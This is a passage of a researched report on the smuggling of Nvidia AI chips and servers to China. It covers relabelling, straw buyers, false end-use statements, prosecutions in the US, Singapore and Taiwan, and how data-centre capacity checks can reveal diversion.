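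The inspectors arrived on 27 May, opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory with photographs of the altered boards. The $1 million then arrived in a bank account that the US government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, but BIS agents also came and this time openly detained the goods. A member of the organisers' group chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

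BIS sent a detention notice on 3 June. Over the next few days, the group discussed whether to claim that Yuan's company had bought or leased the equipment for use in the United States. According to a document in their chat, a second Colorado company in the paper trail was a shell that could not survive close scrutiny. The document also listed missing contracts and goods that nobody could explain.

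Yuan's intentions are not entirely clear from his messages. He wanted a quick reply to the investigators but said it should be based on the facts. In a voice note, he pointed out that the dates on some documents were wrong and asked whether manipulating them would not be "quite obvious". A defence lawyer could present this as an objection to the plan. Prosecutors allege that he was helping to direct the cover story, and he could have worried about being caught while still taking part.

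Yuan's company stored a separate batch of 85 A100 chips, worth about $663,000, in its Virginia office, where an employee was already giving information to the agents. One of the alleged conspirators told this employee to replace Nvidia's labels. The employee said he removed the labels but did not put on new ones, because Yuan thought false labels would look suspicious. A package of several hundred Sandkyan labels then arrived at the office from Hong Kong.

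Agents tracked the 85 chips to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. By then the chips had labels reading "Contactor controllers" and papers for a German company that one of the alleged conspirators had registered at a German consulate in China. Soon after the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan and new papers described the chips as "PCIE Modules", a general name for computer components. BIS detained the shipment before it could leave.

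### Pleas and pending charges

Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling. Hao Global faces probation and a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence in return. The court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but The Wire China's 1 March account of the case mentions no sentence.

Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and, at the time of that account, faced a jury trial in Houston. Gong could receive up to 10 years in prison for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 years for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. The Justice Department alleges that both men worked with employees of the Hong Kong logistics company and of a Chinese technology company. Hsu's guilty plea does not prove that Gong knew what the labels were for or that Yuan knew where the goods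 would go.

Actual sentences can be far below these maximums. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

Prosecutors announced the Houston case in December 2025, on the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. His decision does not help the defendants much. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that the Justice Department still has to prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time.

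### How much evidence there is of splitting

Hsu's plea is strong evidence that Chinese customers used a straw buyer. There is much less evidence that a customer split a large order among several straw buyers to make each part look small, as in the example of the ten companies.

The New Jersey warehouse case comes closest to an order split among straw buyers. O'Neill alleges that the network used multiple straw purchasers, and the pallets came from more than one source. One invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 chips and Australia as their destination. Two bills of lading named a retailer in Massachusetts as the seller. According to Fox, a Singaporean company had bought the separate batch of 85 A100 chips from the same retailer. A supplier that saw only the Australian order could not have known that the chips would end up beside 91 boards of the same model.

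But the document in the organisers' chat described 100 H200 cards, apparently the ones on the Australian invoice, as belonging to another owner. If this is true, the warehouse was collecting goods for at least two customers, and the Australian order may have been small because its real buyer wanted only 100 chips. Small orders sent to one warehouse could come from a single buyer splitting a purchase or from several smugglers using the same freight company.

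Other cases show related practices:

- Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide the order for 300 boards into three transactions. Lenovo knew the total, so this did not hide the size of the purchase from the seller.
- In the Tampa case, Janford allegedly bought from several suppliers. Each supplier would have seen only its own sales, but they all had the same customer name and could have added up the orders if they had compared notes.
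- The men in the Georgia case allegedly named two Thai companies to the same seller, but one after the other.
- The indictment of Greg Lui alleges a scheme worth more than $300 million but cites a purchase order for only 27 servers at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A series of such orders would add up to a large total, but this one order does not reveal whether Lui spread the others among different buyers.

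In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department alleges that a single company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers. If so, a buyer whose false records satisfied the manufacturer did not need to keep its orders small. Splitting orders seems more useful to a buyer that has no established company to buy through, or that must buy from whichever resellers have chips in stock.

Prosecutors may also miss some split orders. An investigation usually begins with one shipment or one informant, and agents who stop a purchase of 16 servers may never find the nine other purchases that made up the order. The public cases cannot show how common splitting is.

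### What a new label hides

A false label can deceive an inspector who does not know the product well. A customs officer who opened one of the New Jersey boxes would have found an unfamiliar brand and a description that matched the paperwork. Even the specialists at BIS could not determine the part and model of 23 of the boards they detained, because of the changes to their labels. The network's own inspectors carried photographs of the altered boards.

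Officials can inspect only a small share of exports, and an export filing that describes the goods as adapters needing no licence gives them little reason to choose that shipment. O'Neill considers false descriptions a common way to avoid inspection and the blank control code a further sign of concealment. A freight company handling sealed boxes may know no more than the officials, although it could ask why the code is missing.

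Repackaging has a similar purpose. The Justice Department alleges that a logistics company in the Super Micro case moved servers into unmarked boxes before they went to China. In another case, it alleges that ALX Solutions, a California company, sent a falsely labelled shipment in December 2024 containing chips that needed a licence for China. ALX had received no payments from the companies that supposedly bought its exports, but numerous payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. Its bank records could therefore reveal the deception even if the packaging looked legitimate.

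Relabelling a chip also doesn't change the manufacturer's sales records. If the chip turns up in China and somebody reads its original serial number, the manufacturer may be able to identify the first customer. For the chips that Hsu bought, Nvidia's records would have led to Lenovo, and Lenovo's to Hao Global. Investigators would still have needed bank and shipping records to identify the real buyer, so using a straw buyer helps protect the real buyer even when the relabelling fails.

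The serial number is usually stored in the hardware as well as printed on it. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's tool for managing its chips, describes the stored number as unique, unchangeable and identical to the one on the board. Putting a new sticker on the hardware does not change the stored number. But the tool can read that number only when the board is installed in a working computer, so it is of little use to an officer looking at a sealed pallet at an airport. It is more useful in a data centre, where an inspector can ask the operator to display the numbers of running machines.

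Inspectors who check only the stickers on servers are easier to fool. In the Super Micro case, workers reportedly used hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (2026). Remote location checks would avoid this problem because they query the chip itself.

Requests for repairs or technical help can also reveal where a chip is, because the manufacturer will normally want its serial number. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. Losing support makes smuggled chips less valuable, especially in a large cluster, where some parts will fail. But a buyer can keep spares or pay an independent repairer, so Nvidia may never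 receive a repair request.

Maruccia reports that an Nvidia spokesman also claimed the company's export controls track all sales of its chips, including second-hand sales. This seems unlikely to be true of the Houston purchases. Hsu's first 60 boards went from Lenovo to Hong Kong in late 2024, and neither affidavit credits Nvidia with finding them. Sales records help most after someone has found a suspicious chip or customer.

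Investigators could search for the false brand name, Sandkyan, which appeared on the boards in New Jersey, in the invoices for the March shipment and on the labels that arrived from Hong Kong. They also followed the word "adapter" back through two months of the shipping company's export filings. An address in Colorado linked the 85 chips from Yuan's office to the shipments to Canada, even though the labels and declared destinations were different.

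## False statements about who will use the servers and where

A false label deceives people who handle the boxes, but the seller already knows what is inside. A buyer who wants to deceive the seller therefore has to lie about who will use the servers and where. Sellers commonly ask for that information in an end-use statement.

### What the buyer signs

Manufacturers and distributors write their own end-use statements, so the wording varies. Most have spaces for the names and addresses of the buyer and the end user, the site where the servers will run, the models and quantities, and what the servers will be used for. The signer usually also promises not to reexport or resell the servers without a licence where US law requires one.

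An officer of the buying company signs the statement, and the seller's compliance staff normally want it before they confirm or ship an order. If the buyer is a reseller, a careful seller also wants a statement from the reseller's customer. The reseller usually collects this second statement and passes it up the chain, so the seller may never speak to the person who signed it. In the Georgia case, English allegedly signed the certifications for both Thai orders himself.

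The seller compares the names with US lists of restricted companies, considers whether the quantity and address make sense, and then releases the order or holds it. It keeps the statement because the EAR requires exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. If investigators later examine the sale, the seller can use the statement to show what the buyer told it, but this helps less if the seller's emails show that its staff did not believe the statement.

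### Three documents with different legal force

US law does not generally require the private end-use statement. A seller asks for it to protect itself, and a buyer who refuses to sign can try another seller. The statement is easy to confuse with two official documents, the BIS consignee statement and the export filing.

The BIS consignee statement, formally the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, supports an application for an export licence. The consignee and the purchaser both sign it. They choose from a list what they will do with the goods, such as use them, resell them in the same country or reexport them to named countries, and they promise to report any change of plan. Exporters need this statement for most licence applications, though there are exceptions, including for government buyers. For many sales to China, they need a statement from the Chinese commerce ministry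 instead.

The exporter or its forwarder must submit the export filing to the US government for almost every AI server that leaves the United States, because even one server costs far more than the $2,500 threshold.

Until 19 November 2026, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so exporters did not need the BIS form that supports a licence application. Only the seller's private paperwork contained the buyer's full account of who would use the servers. The government received part of that account through the export filing, but only if the servers were shipped from the United States.

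A buyer can break US law by lying to a seller. The EAR forbid false statements to the government in connection with an export, including those made indirectly through someone else. A buyer's lie can fall under this rule when the seller copies it into an export filing. The EAR also treat such statements as remaining in effect, so a buyer whose plans change has to correct what it said earlier.

### How a statement can be false, and what could expose it

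A real company can claim to be the end user when it intends to pass the servers on. Singaporean prosecutors allege this of Aperia International, a technology company with a chief executive, a finance chief and a head of sales. A search of the company register would not have exposed the alleged lie, which concerned only what the company would do with the servers. To test such a claim, a supplier could ask to see a contract for enough power and space to run the servers. After delivery, it could visit or ask for serial numbers read from the running machines.

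Some buyers, such as Janford, the supposed property firm in the Tampa case, have no plausible use for the goods. A supplier can find this mismatch with a web search and a phone call, but the buyer can easily avoid it by giving the company a more plausible name. The buyer can also claim to lease servers to other businesses, since a leasing company needs no AI project of its own.

A buyer can also declare the true first destination and conceal the next one. For example, the servers go to Kuala Lumpur as declared, and the carrier's delivery receipt confirms it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States with paperwork that appeared valid. A delivery address belonging to a freight company would be a warning sign at the time of sale. Otherwise, the evidence is in records made after the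 servers arrive, mainly the transit country's customs records.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export, transit and trans-shipment of advanced American AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A smuggler can still misdescribe the goods to Malaysian customs, as the New York shipping company in the Houston case allegedly did to American officials. But a supplier that suspects a resale can now ask whether the buyer applied for a permit.

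A promise not to resell is harder to check than the other claims because it concerns the future. A buyer might sign it honestly and sell the servers six months later when its business fails. To show that the promise was false from the start, investigators need evidence that the buyer already intended to resell, such as an earlier contract with the next customer or a deposit from them. A supplier could ask where the buyer's money came from, but a buyer with a bank loan or a customer willing to pay later may have a good answer.

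A single story can combine several of these lies. The Singapore charges against Aperia's officers allege both a false claim about the end user and a false promise not to transfer the goods.

### The case against Greg Lui

In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of concealing a second destination. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui was indicted on 29 September 2026 and arrested two days later. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money, which each carry up to 20 years in prison, and with outbound smuggling, which carries up to 10. No court has tested the allegations.

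Prosecutors allege that Lui and others gave American manufacturers false documents naming end users in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that freight companies there then sent the servers to China. The Los Angeles Times reports that the customers allegedly included the Chinese government. The scheme allegedly ran through 2023 and 2024 and involved more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips, including A100s and H100s.

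The best-documented order is for 27 servers containing H100 chips, at $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. That is close to the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case. If every server had cost the same, $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers.

According to prosecutors, a packing list shows that the 27 servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list alone would support the story told to the manufacturer, but the email contradicts that story.

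Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, according to Kovar. A shipping company is normally paid to move servers and has no reason to buy hundreds of them. As with Hao Global, the buyer's bank was better placed to see these payments than the manufacturers were.

The Justice Department has not named the manufacturers. Kovar notes that Earthmade's website offers many servers based on Super Micro products and one Dell model, but this does not show who supplied the 27. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee.

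The prosecution still has to prove what Lui knew. At the time, a seller could send H100 servers to Malaysia without a licence unless the seller knew they would go on to China. The email is good evidence of where the 27 servers went, but someone other than Lui wrote it after they had left California. Prosecutors say Lui knew about the export restrictions when he arranged the sales. They will also need evidence that he knew about the Chinese buyers. The false documents could provide it if prosecutors can show that he prepared them or knew they were false.

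### The Singapore prosecution

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day, prosecutors charged Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming with misleading server suppliers.

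K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that no government had supplied it. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he told reporters that the servers had come from Dell and Super Micro and gone on to Malaysia. He believed they might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

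On 6 March, Woon and Wei each received a second charge, so each man faced one charge concerning Dell and one concerning Super Micro. According to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, they allegedly claimed in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient. By 6 March, investigators had seized 42 phones, laptops and other computers.

A week later, prosecutors told the court that the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers* attributes US$250 million of this to the alleged fraud by Woon and Wei, which would leave about US$140 million for Li. These sums predate most of the charges, so they may not match the current case.

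In April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring to deceive Dell's Singapore branch. Between November 2023 and February 2025, she allegedly worked with Woon and Wei to present Aperia as the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July, prosecutors added Asus to the case as a third supplier and brought further charges against all four defendants.

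The table gives the charges against individuals that the police and CNA have described since July.

| Accused | Alleged position | Fraud charges | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia International | Eight | One of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia International | Eight | One of money laundering |
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia International | Similar to those against Woon and Lim | Three of money laundering |
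| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Two | Fraudulent trading, helping someone gain unauthorised access to a bank account, and helping a director neglect his duties |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | None | 41 of consenting to money laundering by the two companies |

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Li allegedly told Super Micro falsely, twice in November 2023, that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to others. He also allegedly said he was an employee of the company, which the police believe he controlled. Luxuriate Your Life faces two fraud charges, and three companies in the Aperia group face eight in total.

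The largest laundering charge concerns a house that Wei bought for about S$55 million. Police allege that about S$38 million of the price came from crime, and they have barred him from selling the house. They have also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

In November 2026, prosecutors extended the case one tier further down the reseller chain, to Aperia's buyers. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that Superphi and NJ Global bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If so, Aperia was selling hundreds of servers in the same period that its officers allegedly told suppliers the group would use the servers itself. Aperia could still have kept some servers and sold others, so the charges may depend on which servers each statement covered.

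Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the value of the 917 servers at more than US$100 million, or a little over $109,000 each if the total was close to that figure. This is well below half of what Lui allegedly paid for an H100 server. Some of the 917 may have been cheaper machines, and Fakti notes that the Singaporean authorities do not claim all of them contained Nvidia chips.

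The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July, according to Reuters' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, and their cases were still pending in mid-November. Shi and the two companies he worked for return to court on 4 January 2027.

### Why Singapore charges the lie

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country adopts on its own. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that the government had no legal obligation to do so, though it expected companies to take such rules into account. Selling a server in breach of the EAR is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to a supplier there can be.

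Prosecutors are using section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud connected with contracts for goods and services and carries up to 20 years in prison. It came into force on 28 July 2023, a few months before the earliest statements in the case. Parliament passed it with other schemes in mind, and the usual example is the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Banks submitted false figures, and prosecutors struggled to identify anyone who had relied on them.

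The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains that Section 424B, unlike the older offence of cheating, does not require a deceived victim. The lie also does not have to be material, meaning important to the other party's decision. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) explains that a materiality test would turn attention back to the victim, when the offence is meant to punish the offender's dishonesty.

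This matters in server cases because it may be hard to present the supplier as a victim. It received full payment, and its sales staff may have doubted the story or not cared whether it was true. A defendant charged with cheating could argue that he deceived nobody, but that argument does not defeat a charge under section 424B.

The law also covers false promises, because a "representation" can concern the speaker's own state of mind, according to the text of the code reproduced by LawPlayer. A buyer who promises not to resell while already planning to has misrepresented a present intention. It is enough that the speaker knew the statement might be untrue.

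Another advantage is that much of the evidence is in Singapore. Shanmugam said his agencies could not see what happened beyond the border, and a charge based on the servers' arrival in China would have depended on records from Malaysia or further away. Prosecutors can use Aperia's emails to suppliers and its sales to two other companies to show that it was not the end user.

Treating the original purchase as fraud also lets prosecutors charge the next buyer. Servers obtained by fraud can count as the proceeds of crime, and a company that acquires them may be guilty of money laundering if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were criminal proceeds. The charges against Superphi and NJ Global rest on this theory, so prosecutors do not have to show that either company lied to Dell or broke an export rule.

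Under this approach, a court could convict every defendant without deciding where the servers ended up, which is the main question about export controls. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the Singapore investigation had not found that the hardware reached China. Customs officers were separately looking at possible offences under Singapore's customs and trade laws, but the charges police announced in July 2026 included none of those.

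### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought a case in August 2026 over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that the United States has never approved for sale to China. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defendants include employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* also give the number of defendants as nine. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight in its headline and describes several of the accused as senior managers, some at the Taiwan branches of international companies.

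EconoTimes reports that prosecutors allege 74 of the 130 servers entered China. If each server held the usual eight chips, those 74 would have contained 592 of the order's 1,040 chips. The allegations are unproved.

The accused include suppliers' employees. A false end-use statement does not deceive a salesperson who knows the real customer, but it can still deceive the compliance department, an auditor or a customs officer. Prosecutors in New York make a related allegation about false records inside Super Micro.

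### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors in the three countries are dealing with similar conduct, but a false statement plays a different part in each case. Taiwan has its own export controls, so its prosecutors can charge an unlicensed export under the Foreign Trade Act. They can also use the Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to knowingly enter false information in a business record if this could harm the public or another person.

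| | United States | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct at issue | Exporting without a required licence, or agreeing to do so | Lying in connection with a contract for goods | Exporting controlled goods without a permit, or falsifying business records |
| Did the goods need a licence? | Prosecutors must prove it | Irrelevant to the fraud charge | Prosecutors must prove it for the export offence only |
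| Must the goods have reached China? | No, for conspiracy | No | No, for false records; the export offence depends on a restricted destination |
| Part played by the false statement | Evidence of intent | The offence itself | The offence itself under the Criminal Code, otherwise evidence |
| State of mind | Wilfulness for the export conspiracy; fraud or knowledge for smuggling | Fraud or dishonesty | Intent for the export offence; knowledge that the record was false for the other |

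Wilfulness is the most demanding of these standards. American prosecutors must show that Lui knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which regulation it broke. A false end-use statement helps them prove this because someone who believes a sale is legal has little reason to invent a customer. Prosecutors could still have charged Lui if his suppliers had not asked for a statement, but they would have had one less document as evidence of what he wanted to hide.

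In Singapore, a defence lawyer could dispute the meaning of "end user". A cloud company that owns servers and rents them out might honestly call itself the end user, since it operates the machines even though its customers run the software. This argument would be reasonable for servers that Aperia kept but much weaker for servers it sold outright, and it does not address the charge that Woon and Wei promised not to transfer the goods.

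In the Keelung case, 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China, and a charge of unlicensed export would rest mainly on those. A charge of falsifying records could cover all 130 if the paperwork for the whole order was false, wherever the other 56 went.

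## Data centres that are invented or too small for the order

A false end-use statement has to name a place where the servers could plausibly run. A company's existing computer room may be enough for five or ten machines. Hundreds of them need a data centre, because one eight-chip server at full load uses about as much electricity as eight American homes and turns nearly all of it into heat. A buyer that means to send a large order to China therefore needs a believable claim about a data centre to support the signed form.

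### Papers that support the story

A careful seller asks for evidence of the data centre before shipping a large order, but each of the usual documents leaves some questions unanswered even when it is genuine.

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | The buyer has rented space, usually with a stated amount of power | Whether the space is ready, and whether the buyer has shown the same lease to other suppliers |
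| Power contract | A utility or landlord has agreed to supply electricity | When the connection will work |
| Building plans and permits | Somebody intends to build | Whether anyone will pay for the building and finish it |
| Customer contracts | There is demand for the computing power | Whether the customer will use the servers at the site or take them away |

Each document also involves someone who can confirm it, such as a landlord or a power company. A seller learns more by phoning them on a number it found independently than by studying a copy of the document. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the deception included false leases.

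Genuine documents can describe a data centre that nobody has built yet. In August 2025 MSFusion, which Megaspeed had listed as a Malaysian subsidiary, bought a data centre site in Johor for 263.2 million ringgit (about $64.5 million), according to The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题* (2026). A year later it still owed 225.9 million ringgit, and the seller's lawyers sent a default notice. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the seller announced that it had been paid in full, but did not say where the money came from. The project may be genuine, but plans for it would not have shown a supplier where servers could run that summer.

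### Invented sites, small sites and sites that servers leave

An invented site is the easiest to expose, because a visit or a recent satellite picture will usually show that the address is, for example, an empty plot or an ordinary office. In the Georgia case, the seller refunded the money after Nvidia tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand.

A real site that is too small for the order is harder to spot than an invented one, because the building exists, the operator answers the phone, and a visitor sees working servers. The seller has to compare the power the ordered servers need with the power available at the site, and a salesperson may never have considered how much power the servers need.

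Some buyers send the servers to a real site with enough room for the order and move them elsewhere later. The lease is valid, and the servers may even run there for a while and pass an inspection. Checks before the sale cannot detect this, so investigators need customs records or a second visit.

### The capacity check

A seller can estimate the power an order needs with one multiplication:

Power at the site = number of servers × power per server × overhead ratio

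Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H100, its eight-chip H100 server, and about 14.3 kilowatts for the newer DGX B200. Other makers' eight-chip servers use the same Nvidia boards, so 10 to 14 kilowatts per server is a fair range. An order for 2,000 servers needs 20 to 28 megawatts for the servers alone.

The overhead ratio, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, accounts for cooling and electrical losses. It is the total power entering the building divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a ratio of 1.3, the 2,000 servers need about 26 to 36 megawatts in total. Data-centre leases normally state the power available for the tenant's equipment, so a seller should compare a lease with the 20 to 28 megawatts that the servers themselves use. A contract for the building's grid connection also has to cover cooling, so the seller should compare it with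 the higher range.

A buyer that leases 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity could run about 490 H100 servers. If it ordered 2,000, the seller would have good reason to ask where the other 1,510 were going.

Bridge Data Centres once set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at one of its Malaysian facilities. If all of that power was available to servers, it could have run about 6,700 H100 servers or 4,800 B200 servers, more than enough for an order of 2,000. But Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned the capacity to another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. A supplier relying on an older document would have counted power that Megaspeed no longer had.

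An honest buyer can fail the check for several reasons:

- It may take delivery in stages as the landlord connects more power.
- It may order early because chips are scarce, and store the servers until a building is ready.
- It may divide them among several sites and mention only the largest.

Manufacturers' power ratings are maximums, and servers often use less, though network switches and storage add to the total. A small shortfall in leased power is therefore weak evidence of a false declaration. A buyer who has leased only a quarter of the power needed should explain why, preferably with a delivery schedule and the addresses of any other sites.

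A dishonest buyer can pass a capacity check by giving several suppliers the same lease. If four suppliers each had an order for 2,000 H100 servers, each would find the lease's 68.4 megawatts ample, although the four orders together need about 82 megawatts. A supplier would have to know about the others' sales to notice the shortfall, and split orders are hard to detect for the same reason.

Malaysia is drafting a law that would require data centre operators to disclose their locations, largest customers, AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Officials could then compare the chips that entered a site with the power it consumes, which would help them find data centres that are invented or too small. Low electricity use might still have an innocent cause, since idle servers use much less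 power than busy ones.

### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying, rents space in real data centres and has bought many servers. Investigators in three countries want to know whether all of those servers stayed where the company said they would. No government has announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. By November she was no longer a director, and the shares belonged to an entity owned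 by a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) names the parent company as Swiftdata, formed in October 2023.

These transfers matter because Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence if its ultimate parent had been Chinese. Accounts of who ran Megaspeed after 2023 also differ. Its filings show Alice Huang leaving the board in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Culper Research, a short seller (which profits when a company's share price falls), quoted an employee in May 2026 as saying she was "actually still our boss". Someone can run a company without being a director or owning shares in it, so none of this proves that Tan's ownership was a pretence.

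Press estimates of Megaspeed's purchases have grown. A New York Times investigation of October 2025, summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, found that the company had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* gives a reported total of $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026, for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Trade records cited by The New York Times show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, in the year to June 2025.

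The company's accounts are consistent with purchases on this scale. Khaleej Times reports that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. A company that had openly resold $2 billion of servers would have reported much more revenue, so the figures look like those of a business that kept its servers and rented them out. But they are weak evidence of where the servers were, because a company could secretly send servers away and leave them on its books.

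Without a list of Megaspeed's servers and leases, an outsider also cannot tell whether its purchases were too large for its data centres. At the price on the Thai purchase order in the Georgia case, $4.8 billion would buy about 18,000 H100 servers. These would need roughly 184 megawatts before cooling, 2.7 times the capacity once set aside at Bridge. But newer servers cost more, so the true number of servers is probably lower, and Megaspeed had other sites.

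### The visits of 2025

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

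The BIS visit on 24 June was a post-shipment verification, a check on whether delivered goods were where the buyer had said they would be. Alice Huang was present. Financial Express (2026) described the check as voluntary. How much such a visit can establish depends on how many machines the inspectors see, and Tom's Hardware notes that Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns, what BIS examined or whether officials identified any violations.

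Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Senate testimony on 3 December 2026 that an Nvidia team had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* (in Malay). Under further questioning, he said that some equipment was still in boxes and that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to inspect part of it. When Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, learned of this, he stopped sales to Megaspeed.

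A buyer that takes delivery before its building is ready would probably keep the servers in their boxes. But boxed servers are also easier to move than installed ones, and an inspector who cannot open a box does not know what is in it. Megaspeed's apparent reluctance is therefore more suspicious than the boxes themselves, although Jensen Huang was relaying his staff's impression and said he learned of the episode only later.

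Jensen Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He accepted that other people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He had been less cautious in November 2025, when he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", five months after Teter had acted. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. He replied that the investigations at the time had not led Nvidia to believe Megaspeed diverted chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he could not recall when he learned of the sales ban.

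Sources disagree on the date of that ban. The US agencies and Jensen Huang put it in June 2025, while a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony puts it in October. A trade record from the data company Sayari shows a shipment of Nvidia boards reaching Speedmatrix after both dates, on 18 November 2025. This fits Teter's admission that he may not have told Nvidia's customers in the region to stop selling to Megaspeed.

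Megaspeed cites the same inspections in its defence. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out checks or reviews in the previous six months, and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers. Jensen Huang's account of the Malaysian visit partly supports this. But the ministry said in November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine monitoring, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026).

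Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says media claims about it lack verifiable evidence. It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export rules.

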